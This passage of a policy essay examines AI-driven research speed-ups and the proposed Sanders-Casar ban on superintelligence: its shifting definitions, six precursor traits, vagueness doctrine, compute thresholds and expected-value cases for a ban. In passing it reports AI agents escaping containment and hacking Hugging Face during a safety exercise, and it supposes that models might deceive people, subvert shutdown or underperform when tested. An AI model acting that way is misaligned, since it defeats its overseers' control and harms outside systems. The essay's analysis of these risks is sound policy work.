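If K follows its old trend, tripling S requires nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused and gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported that unreleased models make them about twelve times as productive.

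The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of their own speed. In a METR experiment with data from early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A follow-up became unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Those developers may be the ones AI helps most, so the follow-up probably underestimated the benefit.

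Output counts are also an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The benchmark results are better evidence than either kind of figure because they measure the models that the research produced.

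The findings weaken two sceptical arguments. Chollet's view that a better "brain" hardly helps, because the surrounding civilisation is the bottleneck, is hard to reconcile with a company that seems to have doubled its pace largely through AI. So is Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate, on which extra thinking is useless without more computing power for experiments, given METR's attribution. But METR's assessment gives little reason to doubt Thorstad's claim that growth won't continue through many orders of magnitude. Doubling the pace puts two years of progress into one, while an intelligence explosion that put three years of progress into three months would need twelve times the old pace.

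Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. We can't tell from one doubling whether it will. If each improvement in AI is speeding up the next, the pace should keep rising, to three or four times the old rate and beyond, even when computing power grows no faster than before. If the gains came from a few new methods or from automating the easiest tasks, the pace should level off at around twice the old rate or fall back. Another year of benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, would do much to distinguish these possibilities, provided the tests were hard enough for the newest models and a second team could see the evidence Anthropic withheld. The rate of new discoveries would be a useful check on the benchmarks. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have begun to examine public records of new results in cybersecurity,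 mathematics and algorithms for signs that AI has increased that rate.

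## Whether a law can define superintelligence

A bill in the US Congress would permanently ban superintelligence and make it a crime to develop a system that can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Judges may soon have to decide whether an AI system can speed up that research. The bill's sponsors also had to define superintelligence, and they gave two different definitions within three weeks.

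### Two versions of one definition

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary from before the bill's introduction, defined superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system that only matches people across a broad range is an AGI, so a ban using this definition would have covered AGI. It would have outlawed a machine exactly as good as a competent person at everything, even though such a machine would fall far short of the Statement's standard of significantly outperforming all humans.

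According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill as introduced, S. 5493, covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Matching people is no longer enough, and "most" has replaced "a broad range". The wording is now close to that of the Future of Life Institute's press release, which also says "most", but still much looser than that of the Statement itself, which says "essentially all".

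The bill also doesn't specify which humans a machine must outperform. The Statement compares the machine with "all humans", whereas the bill refers to human performance in general. An average adult can't read a chest X-ray, draft a patent or prove a new theorem. A model that did all three as well as a middling professional would be much closer to superintelligence if the standard is the average adult, but it wouldn't yet meet the standard on any of the three tasks if the standard is the best specialist.

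The phrase "domains or tasks" also leaves open which of the two to count. Suppose a tester lists ten domains, with 100 tasks in mathematics and five in each of the other nine. A system that wins at every mathematical task and nothing else has won 100 of the 145 tasks (69%) but only one of the ten domains. Because the bill uses "or", a prosecutor could count tasks and ignore domains.

The summary makes evasion harder by covering systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level, as well as those already there. Without such a rule, a developer could train a superintelligence, switch off its knowledge of law and medicine, and sell it as a less capable system. The rule would also cover the adaptable system that LeCun and his colleagues hope to build, if it could learn a new profession in a day. "Easily" is also vague, but a day of training at little cost would presumably qualify.

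The bill also has a second definition, which treats an AI system as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. This definition could cover the uneven machine that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, even if it never outperformed people at most tasks. But nobody can safely test directly whether a system could destroy humanity, so examiners would have to infer it from smaller tests, such as whether the system can help design a pathogen.

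Violations of the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to the Associated Press (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The sponsors' summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company, and compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

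Separately, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define by the amount of computation used in training. According to Stan, the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

### Six warning signs

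The bill also prohibits systems that might lead to superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed any of them, including systems that a company used only internally.

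The first trait on the list is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Schlangen also names the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The bill's announcement by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous ability the ban would cover.

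These traits are easier to test for than superintelligence. An examiner can ask a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds. But the first trait doesn't specify how much of AI research a system must automate. Programs have automated some parts for years, such as trying thousands of settings for a neural network and keeping the best. If automating any part counts, the bill would prohibit software that nobody considers dangerous. If a system must automate the whole process, today's models don't qualify, going by what METR found at Anthropic.

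The bill doesn't specify how large a speedup counts as "greatly accelerate." METR's rough attribution implies that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Juries might disagree about whether that is enough. METR also needed eleven weeks inside the company to produce the estimate.

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) appears only once in the bill, and Schlangen points out that the bill never defines it. In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI". He then said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. This narrower bill would have to define the term. It couldn't simply prohibit AI from contributing to better AI, because engineers already use AI to write much of their code. It could prohibit specific practices, such as letting AI systems choose, run and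 judge experiments on their successors without a person approving each large training run. An inspector could check company records for that approval without measuring how much faster the research had become.

### Other definitions

Senator Josh Hawley defined superintelligence in an earlier bill, S. 2938, which he introduced in September 2025. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor. The bill describes artificial superintelligence by three features: it can operate on its own for long periods, it matches or exceeds humans across most domains, and it may be able to modify itself in ways that get around human control. The first and third features exclude a system that only answers questions, however well. Hawley's bill would require the Secretary of Energy to establish a programme for evaluating advanced AI (U.S.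 Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025), but it wouldn't by itself ban superintelligence.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international treaty in 2025 whose main limits apply to computation, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a system was smarter than people. The draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. For further training of an existing model, the cap would be 10²³.

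The draft would also place any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s under monitoring. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that rate, 16 of them would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16\times 0.4\times 10^{15}}\approx 1.6\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about five years, to reach the prohibited level. Someone who kept to a small, unmonitored cluster would therefore find it very slow to break the main rule in secret.

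President Trump has begun using "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he preferred the term because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call. On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in most new documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new term incorporates the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of human-defined objectives, which includes spam filters.

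The order wouldn't widen the proposed ban, because courts follow a statute's own definition even when others use the word differently. But it also directs the president's science adviser to propose a new federal definition of "super intelligence" for Congress to enact. If Congress enacted that definition and also passed the ban, federal law would contain two nearly identical terms, one covering almost all AI and the other covering only the AI that the ban prohibits.

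### A chess engine, a 2026 model and a system that can't tune pianos

Three cases show where the definitions disagree. The first is an ordinary chess engine. The second is Astra, which OpenAI released on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. OpenAI's president said Astra could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The third is an imaginary system that far outperforms every human at all mental work except piano tuning, where a good tuner still beats it.

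| Definition | Chess engine | Astra | All but piano tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | No | Yes |
| Press release: better than all humans at most cognitive tasks | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's summary: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range | No | Yes | Yes |
| S. 5493: beats human performance in most domains or tasks | No | Depends on which humans | Yes |
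| S. 5493: could destroy or disempower humanity | No | Probably not | Probably |
| S. 5493: any precursor trait | Probably not | Very likely | Almost certainly |
| Hawley's bill: autonomous, at or above human level in most domains, may modify itself | No | Arguable | Yes, if it can act on its own |
| Treaty draft: over 10²⁴ training operations | No | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Executive order: makes predictions or decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

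The piano-tuning system is an easy case for every definition that compares machines with people. The US government's standard classification of jobs has 867 detailed occupations, so doing worse than people at one of them is a trivial exception. If a ban said "all tasks" rather than "essentially all tasks", a developer could escape it by deliberately making its system bad at one trade.

The compute limit might miss the same system, because someone could build it with fewer than 10²⁴ operations if researchers found a much more efficient way to train AI. The treaty's limit would then allow the most capable machine in the table while prohibiting many that are less capable.

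The chess engine is almost as easy to classify. The only possible complication is the precursor trait of modifying its own functions. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and adjusting its own neural network after each batch of games, and a very literal judge might say that this counts. Sensible regulators wouldn't prosecute anyone for it, but a law with 20-year sentences shouldn't rely on their good judgment.

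Astra is hard to classify. The Statement's text excludes it because current models still have important weaknesses, while the summary includes it because those models match people across a broad range of tasks. Under S. 5493, the answer depends on whether a court compares it with typical people or with specialists. The definitions therefore agree about machines far below or far above the line, but disagree about the kind that leading companies now build. Vague words normally have borderline cases, but the vagueness is most harmful here because those companies have to decide now what they may train next.

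### What the bill's opponents say

Schlangen's main complaint is that the bill would punish developers for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. He adds that it would also cover systems already in use. The bill's sponsors said when they introduced it that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both traits. By the sponsors' own account, then, it would outlaw AI that the leading laboratories have already built. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over what counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but he thinks "automate" needs no such qualifier.

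He is probably right that the bill covers today's leading models. "Automate" is less clear than he suggests, for the reason already given, but the hacking trait alone is enough. According to Axios, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The sponsors cited this attack as a reason for the bill, so they may not consider it a mistake that the bill covers such systems. Casar has said only that the bill would not pause all AI.

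Schlangen objects that the bill covers too much, which is different from saying that superintelligence has no meaning. He can tell that current models have some of the listed traits only because the traits are fairly clear. A critic can consistently say that the traits are too broad and that "superintelligence" is too vague, since these are separate parts of the bill, and fixing one would not fix the other.

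Other opponents say little about the definition. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2026), a think tank for science and technology policy, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, which assumes that a ban would give up something valuable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accepts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and that the country needs an AI agency. He objects to a permanent ban that the United States would impose on itself alone. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

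The strict claim that nobody can define superintelligence comes mostly from scholars such as Narayanan and Kapoor. If they are right about every available definition, S. 5493 has a problem that no amendment can solve. But the bill defines superintelligence partly by what a system could do to humanity, which can be understood using the concepts Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, capability and power. They would doubt that any system will gain so much power, but that is different from objecting that the term can't be defined.

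### How courts treat vague crimes

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a court can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so vague that officials can enforce it as they please. Judges expect more precision from criminal laws than from civil ones, but they tolerate more vagueness if a law punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

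The leading recent case is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law lengthened the sentences of people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, such as burglary, and guess how risky that version was. The Supreme Court struck the phrase down as too vague, and rejected the idea that a vague provision is valid merely because some conduct clearly falls under it.

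A machine that outperformed everyone at everything except piano tuning would plainly be superintelligent. That example is a good answer to a philosopher who says the word means nothing, but it isn't enough to defend the ban in an American court, which would also ask whether a developer near the boundary could have known which side it was on.

But in the same judgment, the Court said it did not doubt the validity of laws that require juries to apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A trial over superintelligence would concern a real system that both sides' experts could test. On this point, the main definition looks safer than the phrase "could lead to", which requires people to predict how the whole technology will develop. A court could reduce that difficulty by reading the prohibition as covering only the six listed traits.

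Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, acting recklessly usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so the impossibility claim could become a legal defence. An engineer who sincerely believed superintelligence was impossible would not be knowingly ignoring the risk of building one. The same engineer could still be guilty under the precursor rule, because a person can see that a model can hack into computers without having any opinion about superintelligence. The traits therefore make the bill easier to enforce against sceptics.

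A vaguely worded ban could last longer in Britain, where legislators have also taken up the idea in a bill, than in the United States, because British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. They can interpret an unclear offence narrowly, and under the Human Rights Act 1998 they can declare that it conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires the law to define crimes clearly enough for people to foresee what will make them guilty. Such a declaration would leave the ban in force until Parliament changed it.

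### Settling a vague word by proxy

Legislatures pass laws with vague terms all the time. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime to make a contract "in restraint of trade", although nearly every contract restrains trade a little. In 1911 the Supreme Court limited the Act to unreasonable restraints, and in 1913 it rejected the argument that this standard was too vague for a criminal law. Over the following decades, judges added firmer rules, such as one that makes price-fixing between competitors illegal even if the prices are reasonable. The term is still vague, but company lawyers now know most of what the Act prohibits.

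A ban on superintelligence can't rely on courts to clarify it the way the Sherman Act did. Judges clarified that law by deciding cases after companies had broken it, and a country could survive a few cartels in the meantime. If supporters of the ban are right about the danger, the first violation might do so much harm that courts never get to decide a second case. A regulator would have to set the details in advance.

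The bill would create a new department. According to Roll Call, companies would submit plans to it before they began development and get its final approval before releasing a system to the public. A company unsure whether its next model would break the law could therefore ask the department. The department could also turn the definition into a test. For example, it might list 20 fields, recruit ten leading specialists in each, and treat a system as superintelligent if it beat all ten in at least 18 fields. The piano-tuning system would fail in at most one field, so it would be illegal. A model that won in only eight fields would be legal, at least under the main definition.

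There is no good reason to choose 18 rather than 17, but many workable laws use similarly arbitrary thresholds. Most American states set the limit for drink-driving at a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, although drivers don't suddenly become dangerous at that level. The limit is a proxy for being unfit to drive. Courts convict some people who could have driven home safely, and legislators accept this because police can measure alcohol at the roadside.

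A more serious drawback of the test by specialists is that somebody has to build a system before anyone can test it. Developers may also deliberately aim for a poor result, and so may the system, if it can tell it is being tested. A limit on computation avoids both problems, because a developer knows roughly how many operations training will use before it starts. The proposals set very different limits.

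| Proposal | Training operations | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft | 10²² | Monitoring |
| Treaty draft | 10²⁴ | Prohibition |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | 10²⁵ | Pause, then a charter |
| Hawley's bill | 10²⁶ | Federal evaluation |

None of these numbers marks the point at which AI becomes superintelligent. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The treaty draft would have prohibited GPT-4 and the Sanders-Casar bill would have paused it, although it was far from superintelligent. Hawley's limit, which CongressDocket describes, would not have applied to it.

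Nuclear law has a better proxy. Nobody can build an atomic bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, so governments control those materials instead of trying to judge who knows enough to build a bomb. The amount of material needed doesn't fall by two-thirds every year. The amount of computation needed to reach a given level of AI does, if Genewein and colleagues' cautious estimate of threefold annual gains in efficiency is right. At that rate, it falls tenfold in

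$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3}\approx 2.1\ \text{years}$$

A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2026 would take 10²⁵ around the end of 2028 and 10²⁴ by early 2031. A fixed limit would therefore become looser each year while still covering large but harmless systems. Hawley's bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of advanced AI, but Congress has to approve it, which could easily take more than two years, and by then the limit would be out of date. The treaty draft would let an international body lower the limits as algorithms improved, which would be faster but would give officials the power to change what is illegal.

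Lawmakers can use other measurable quantities. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another American bill, defines data centres partly by a power load of 20 megawatts. An inspector can read that from an electricity meter, but can't tell from the reading whether the chips are training a language model or doing something else.

Proxies thus make a law on superintelligence specific enough to enforce, but they also prohibit or delay many systems that are not superintelligent. Drafters can reduce this problem by letting developers challenge a system's classification. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has especially powerful capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but allows the developer to argue that it doesn't. A similar rule in a ban would exempt some harmless systems, but the developer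 and the regulator would again have to argue about what the system can do and how far that is from superintelligence.

### When a conditional ban would end

If "superintelligence" has no meaning, scientists can never reach the consensus on safety that the Statement sets as a condition for lifting its ban. They could agree that a particular program was safe, but not that it was superintelligent. The ban, which its supporters describe as temporary, could then never end.

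This argument works only if "superintelligence" means nothing, but the word is merely vague. Scientists don't need an exact boundary to judge a particular plan. Suppose a laboratory published a full design for a system it expected to outperform the best specialists in every field, along with its method for keeping the system under control. Researchers could examine the method and agree or disagree that it would work, even if they disliked the word. A drafter worried about the condition could therefore ask for consensus on a specific design.

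Counting the votes would still be awkward if some scientists rejected the question. Suppose that in a poll of 100 scientists, 30 say that superintelligence is a meaningless term and decline to judge whether it would be safe. Of the other 70, 60 say that developers could build it safely. That is 86% of those who answered the question and 60% of everyone polled, and only the first figure would look much like a broad consensus. Such refusals are plausible, since one expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey objected that he or she didn't know what a typical human was. If refusals count against consensus, scientists who consider the term meaningless could help keep the ban in place.

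The condition about public support has a similar weakness, because "superintelligence" may now mean different things to different voters. When a pollster asks about developing superintelligence, someone who has picked up the president's usage may think of the chatbot on their phone. A pollster can avoid this by describing the system instead of naming it, but the Statement doesn't specify what question the public should answer.

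Sanders and Casar avoid the problem of consensus by giving their permanent ban no lifting condition. Their pause on advanced AI ends once a new department has its staff and rules, which people can check without agreeing on what superintelligence is. The pause could still last a long time, because a president who disliked the department could leave its posts empty. Congress can repeal any law it has passed, so even the permanent ban on superintelligence would last only until Congress and the president, or a veto-proof majority in Congress, wanted to end it.

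## Whether a ban on something impossible would be harmless or pointless

Someone who believes that nobody can build a superintelligence may consider a ban harmless, because it would prohibit nothing that anyone could do, or pointless, because legislators should spend their effort on real problems. Both views assume that the ban would not affect existing AI, but whether it would depends on what triggers the ban.

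### What a sceptic would give up

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of "if-then commitments" for AI, argues along these lines in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In such a commitment, a company or government promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to pause development if they aren't. His main example is the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. People who expect that ability soon would expect the promise to bring protections soon. People who think it will take a very long time, or never come, would expect the promise to require little more than some testing, so both groups can accept it without settling their disagreement.

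The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, has proposed a treaty under which the United States, China and other countries would stop potentially unsafe training if AI came too close to escaping human control. A sceptic who is sure that this will never happen could sign the treaty and expect to carry on as before.

The argument that banning something impossible is harmless or pointless applies to a superintelligence ban only if the ban covers nothing short of superintelligence. Most of the proposals rely on proxies, such as training compute or the precursor traits in the Sanders-Casar bill, and a system can meet those even if no one can build a superintelligence.

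| | Superintelligence itself triggers the ban | Proxies trigger the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | May prevent a disaster, but acts late. Gives up any benefits of superintelligence | Acts earlier. Gives up those benefits and some lesser systems too |
| Superintelligence is impossible | Forbids nothing that anyone can build | Gives up some lesser systems, with no superintelligence to prevent |

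The ban is nearly harmless only in the lower left cell, and even there somebody has to pay for the tests. Developers might also avoid lawful projects for fear of being prosecuted under a vaguely worded ban.

A ban that takes effect only once somebody has built a superintelligence would not restrict anything sceptics think is possible, but it would also give the least protection if they are wrong. Karnofsky suggests adding a buffer, so that the protections start when test results indicate that a dangerous ability is near. But a buffer is itself a proxy for that ability, and the wider it is, the more harmless systems it covers.

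The proxies in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would have serious drawbacks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's lead, putting sensitive information at risk during inspections and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. It would also create some openings for authoritarian governments, though they think fewer than the present course does. Under the treaty, nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and was far from superintelligent.

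The draft would also restrict research on algorithms. *Why a research ban?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why some supporters want this. If better algorithms let people train powerful AI on ordinary computers, governments would need far more intrusive measures to prevent superintelligence, and those measures would fail sooner. But if superintelligence is impossible, the restriction would only keep useful AI more expensive than necessary.

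Better inspection could reduce these losses. According to *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the more reliably inspectors can tell that nobody is doing dangerous work, the more activities a halt can allow.

A ban on something impossible can do terrible harm. England's Witchcraft Act of 1604 punished people with death for something nobody can do, and courts accepted proxies such as unusual marks on the skin as evidence. In 1735 Parliament replaced this crime with one that people could actually commit, pretending to have magical powers. A ban on superintelligence would also rely on proxies, but these would measure real abilities, some of them dangerous, so the two cases differ a great deal.

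### A law that never mentions superintelligence

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks a law could avoid the problem by naming harms instead. He debated the Statement with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, in The Cognitive Revolution's episode *Superintelligence*. Tegmark would require companies to satisfy independent experts before releasing a powerful system, much as drug companies must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration. He would be happy to start by requiring only a good quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the US government.

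The requirement could be hard to meet even if no machine could ever do that. Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative. He said aviation regulators ask for specific facts about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Nobody yet has a comparable list for AI. He also expected established industries to press an agency with the power to block new models into using that power for other purposes, such as protecting jobs.

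Tegmark's rule would burden developers even if superintelligence were impossible, but how much would depend on the evidence the agency demanded. A translation program could probably pass by filing a short form. Tegmark would sort systems into several risk classes, as drug regulators do, and reserve the hardest tests for the most powerful systems.

### How likely superintelligence would have to be

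A ban that costs something may still be worth having if superintelligence is only fairly unlikely. Suppose a ban would avert 500 units of harm if superintelligence is possible, and would cost 20 units either way. If p is the probability that superintelligence is possible, the ban is worth its cost when

$$500p>20,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>0.04$$

Someone who puts the probability at 10% should expect the ban to avert 50 units of harm and cause 20. At 1%, it would avert only five, and the sceptic would be right to oppose it. If superintelligence itself triggered the ban, the ban would cause only half a unit of harm but would avert just 100, before weighting by probability, because it would act so late. It would avert more harm than it caused at any probability above 0.5%.

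The figure of 500 combines several guesses. For example, a catastrophe might do 10,000 units of harm. If superintelligence is possible, there might be a 50% chance that somebody would build one without a ban, a 20% chance that it would then cause the catastrophe, and a 50% chance that a ban would prevent this:

$$10{,}000\times0.5\times0.2\times0.5=500$$

If the ban had only a 10% chance of working, it would avert 100 units, and the probability of superintelligence would have to be above 20% to justify the ban. A longer ban also raises the break-even probability. If the ban costs 20 units a year for ten years, the total is 200, and with the original 500 units of harm averted, the break-even probability rises to 40%. A conditional ban on something impossible could last much longer than ten years.

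A person can also be sure that superintelligence is possible and still reject the ban. Ball said that the laws of physics don't rule out dangerous AI, but put the chance of an extreme catastrophe at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance that people would lose control at more than 90% if AI remained unregulated. If these figures replace the combined 10% chance of catastrophe in the example, the ban averts half a unit of harm on Ball's estimate and 4,500 units on Tegmark's. A proof that superintelligence is possible wouldn't settle their disagreement about how dangerous it is.

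Ball later wrote that he had made up his figure on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such numbers in general in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but they say neither method works for AI catastrophes. Forecasters' estimates are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. On this view, nobody can say whether the probability of superintelligence is above or below 4%.

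*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that people often have to decide without good statistics. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned against launching it in cold weather. They had too few past launches to calculate the risk, but NASA still had to choose whether to launch. A legislature that does nothing about superintelligence is also making a choice. The worked case doesn't settle that choice, but people who use it have to state which of their guesses they disagree about.

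The title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* refers to the principle that a bigger possible disaster justifies action at a lower probability. Applied without limit, the principle leads to Pascal's mugging, in which someone can justify almost any demand by describing a large enough disaster. If the harm in the example were 500 billion units, the ban would be justified at a probability of four in a hundred billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are far from tiny. That is true of many published estimates, but the objection still applies to anyone who relies on an enormous harm to make up for a tiny probability.

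### When the argument for impossibility is wrong

A sceptic might say that the probability is simply zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why an argument that something is impossible doesn't justify this. Let s be the chance that the argument is sound, a the chance of the event if it is, and b the chance of the event if it isn't. The overall chance is then

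$$p=s\,a+(1-s)\,b$$

A proof that superintelligence is impossible rules it out only if the proof is correct. The remaining chance of superintelligence depends on how likely the proof is to contain a mistake and how likely superintelligence would be if it does.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is badly flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if the report is flawed, the real chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The same doubt would hardly change an estimate of 10%, so it matters mainly for claims that something is almost certain or almost impossible.

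Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. In 1954, American weapons designers expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

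Physicists made a similar mistake before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York. They argued that the collider wouldn't destroy the Earth because natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Moon or the visible stars. Five years after it opened, two other researchers pointed out that in a universe where such disasters were common, only people on planets that had escaped them would be around to look at the evidence. The risk was still tiny in the corrected calculation.

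*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses how courts should treat such assurances. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that his reasoning contained a mistake was surely much larger. A judge deciding whether superintelligence is impossible would also need to ask how often arguments of that kind are wrong.

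Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure of an argument that superintelligence is impossible, and would put the chance of superintelligence at 50% if the argument failed. The overall probability is then 5%, which is enough to justify the ban in the worked case. On these figures, the sceptic would have to be more than 92% sure of the argument to reject the ban. Few arguments about the limits of computation or machine learning deserve that much confidence, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggests.

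Several independent arguments can justify more confidence than one. If a sceptic has two, and is 80% sure of each, the chance that both fail is 4%, and the probability of superintelligence falls to 2%. This calculation requires the arguments to be independent, but the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues and the argument of Landgrebe and Smith both assume that a machine would have to learn or model human behaviour. If a machine can outperform people in some other way, both arguments fail.

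Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. Sceptics have a weaker case for saying the same of superintelligence, because large companies are deliberately trying to build it.

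Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that the risks of a ban cancel out its benefits. They think limiting powerful AI to a few organisations could make a catastrophe more likely, because everyone would depend on the same few models and only a few researchers could study them closely. If a ban is as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one, the 500 units of averted harm disappear, even if superintelligence is certainly possible. This is a better objection than impossibility, but it applies most directly to rules that let a few companies continue. A ban that applied to everyone would do less to concentrate power among developers, though it might concentrate power in governments.

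### Counting the losses consistently

If a superintelligence can't exist, it can't cure a disease, and a ban on it can't delay the cure. So a critic who says that superintelligence is impossible can't also object that a ban would deprive people of its benefits.

Critics who are only unsure whether superintelligence is possible can count some of its lost benefits against a ban. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports the technology-policy analyst Daniel Castro's view that such systems may never exist but that banning them would be "unilateral disarmament". These claims are consistent as long as "may never" leaves a real chance that they will. If superintelligence would also bring 100 units of benefit, a ban would prevent a net 400 units of harm if superintelligence is possible, and the break-even probability would rise from 4% to 5%. With benefits of 480 units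 or more, the ban would not be a net gain at any probability. But that objection depends on expecting superintelligence to be hugely beneficial, and if the probability is zero, the ban forgoes no benefits.

A ban could block useful systems that fall short of superintelligence, and that loss would matter whether or not superintelligence is possible. Ball imagines a model that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up many sciences and become better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expects something like it by about 2030, without the dangers that worry Tegmark, and fears that any legal definition of superintelligence would ban it. A critic who calls superintelligence impossible can consistently object to losing this model only if they don't count it as a superintelligence. Ball himself wonders how it could fail to be one, and it might well count as one under the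 Sanders-Casar bill's looser wording.

If nobody can build a superintelligence, China can't build one either, so a country that bans superintelligence can't lose a race to build it. The country could still fall behind in ordinary AI if its ban used proxies that also restricted ordinary systems and other countries had no such rules.

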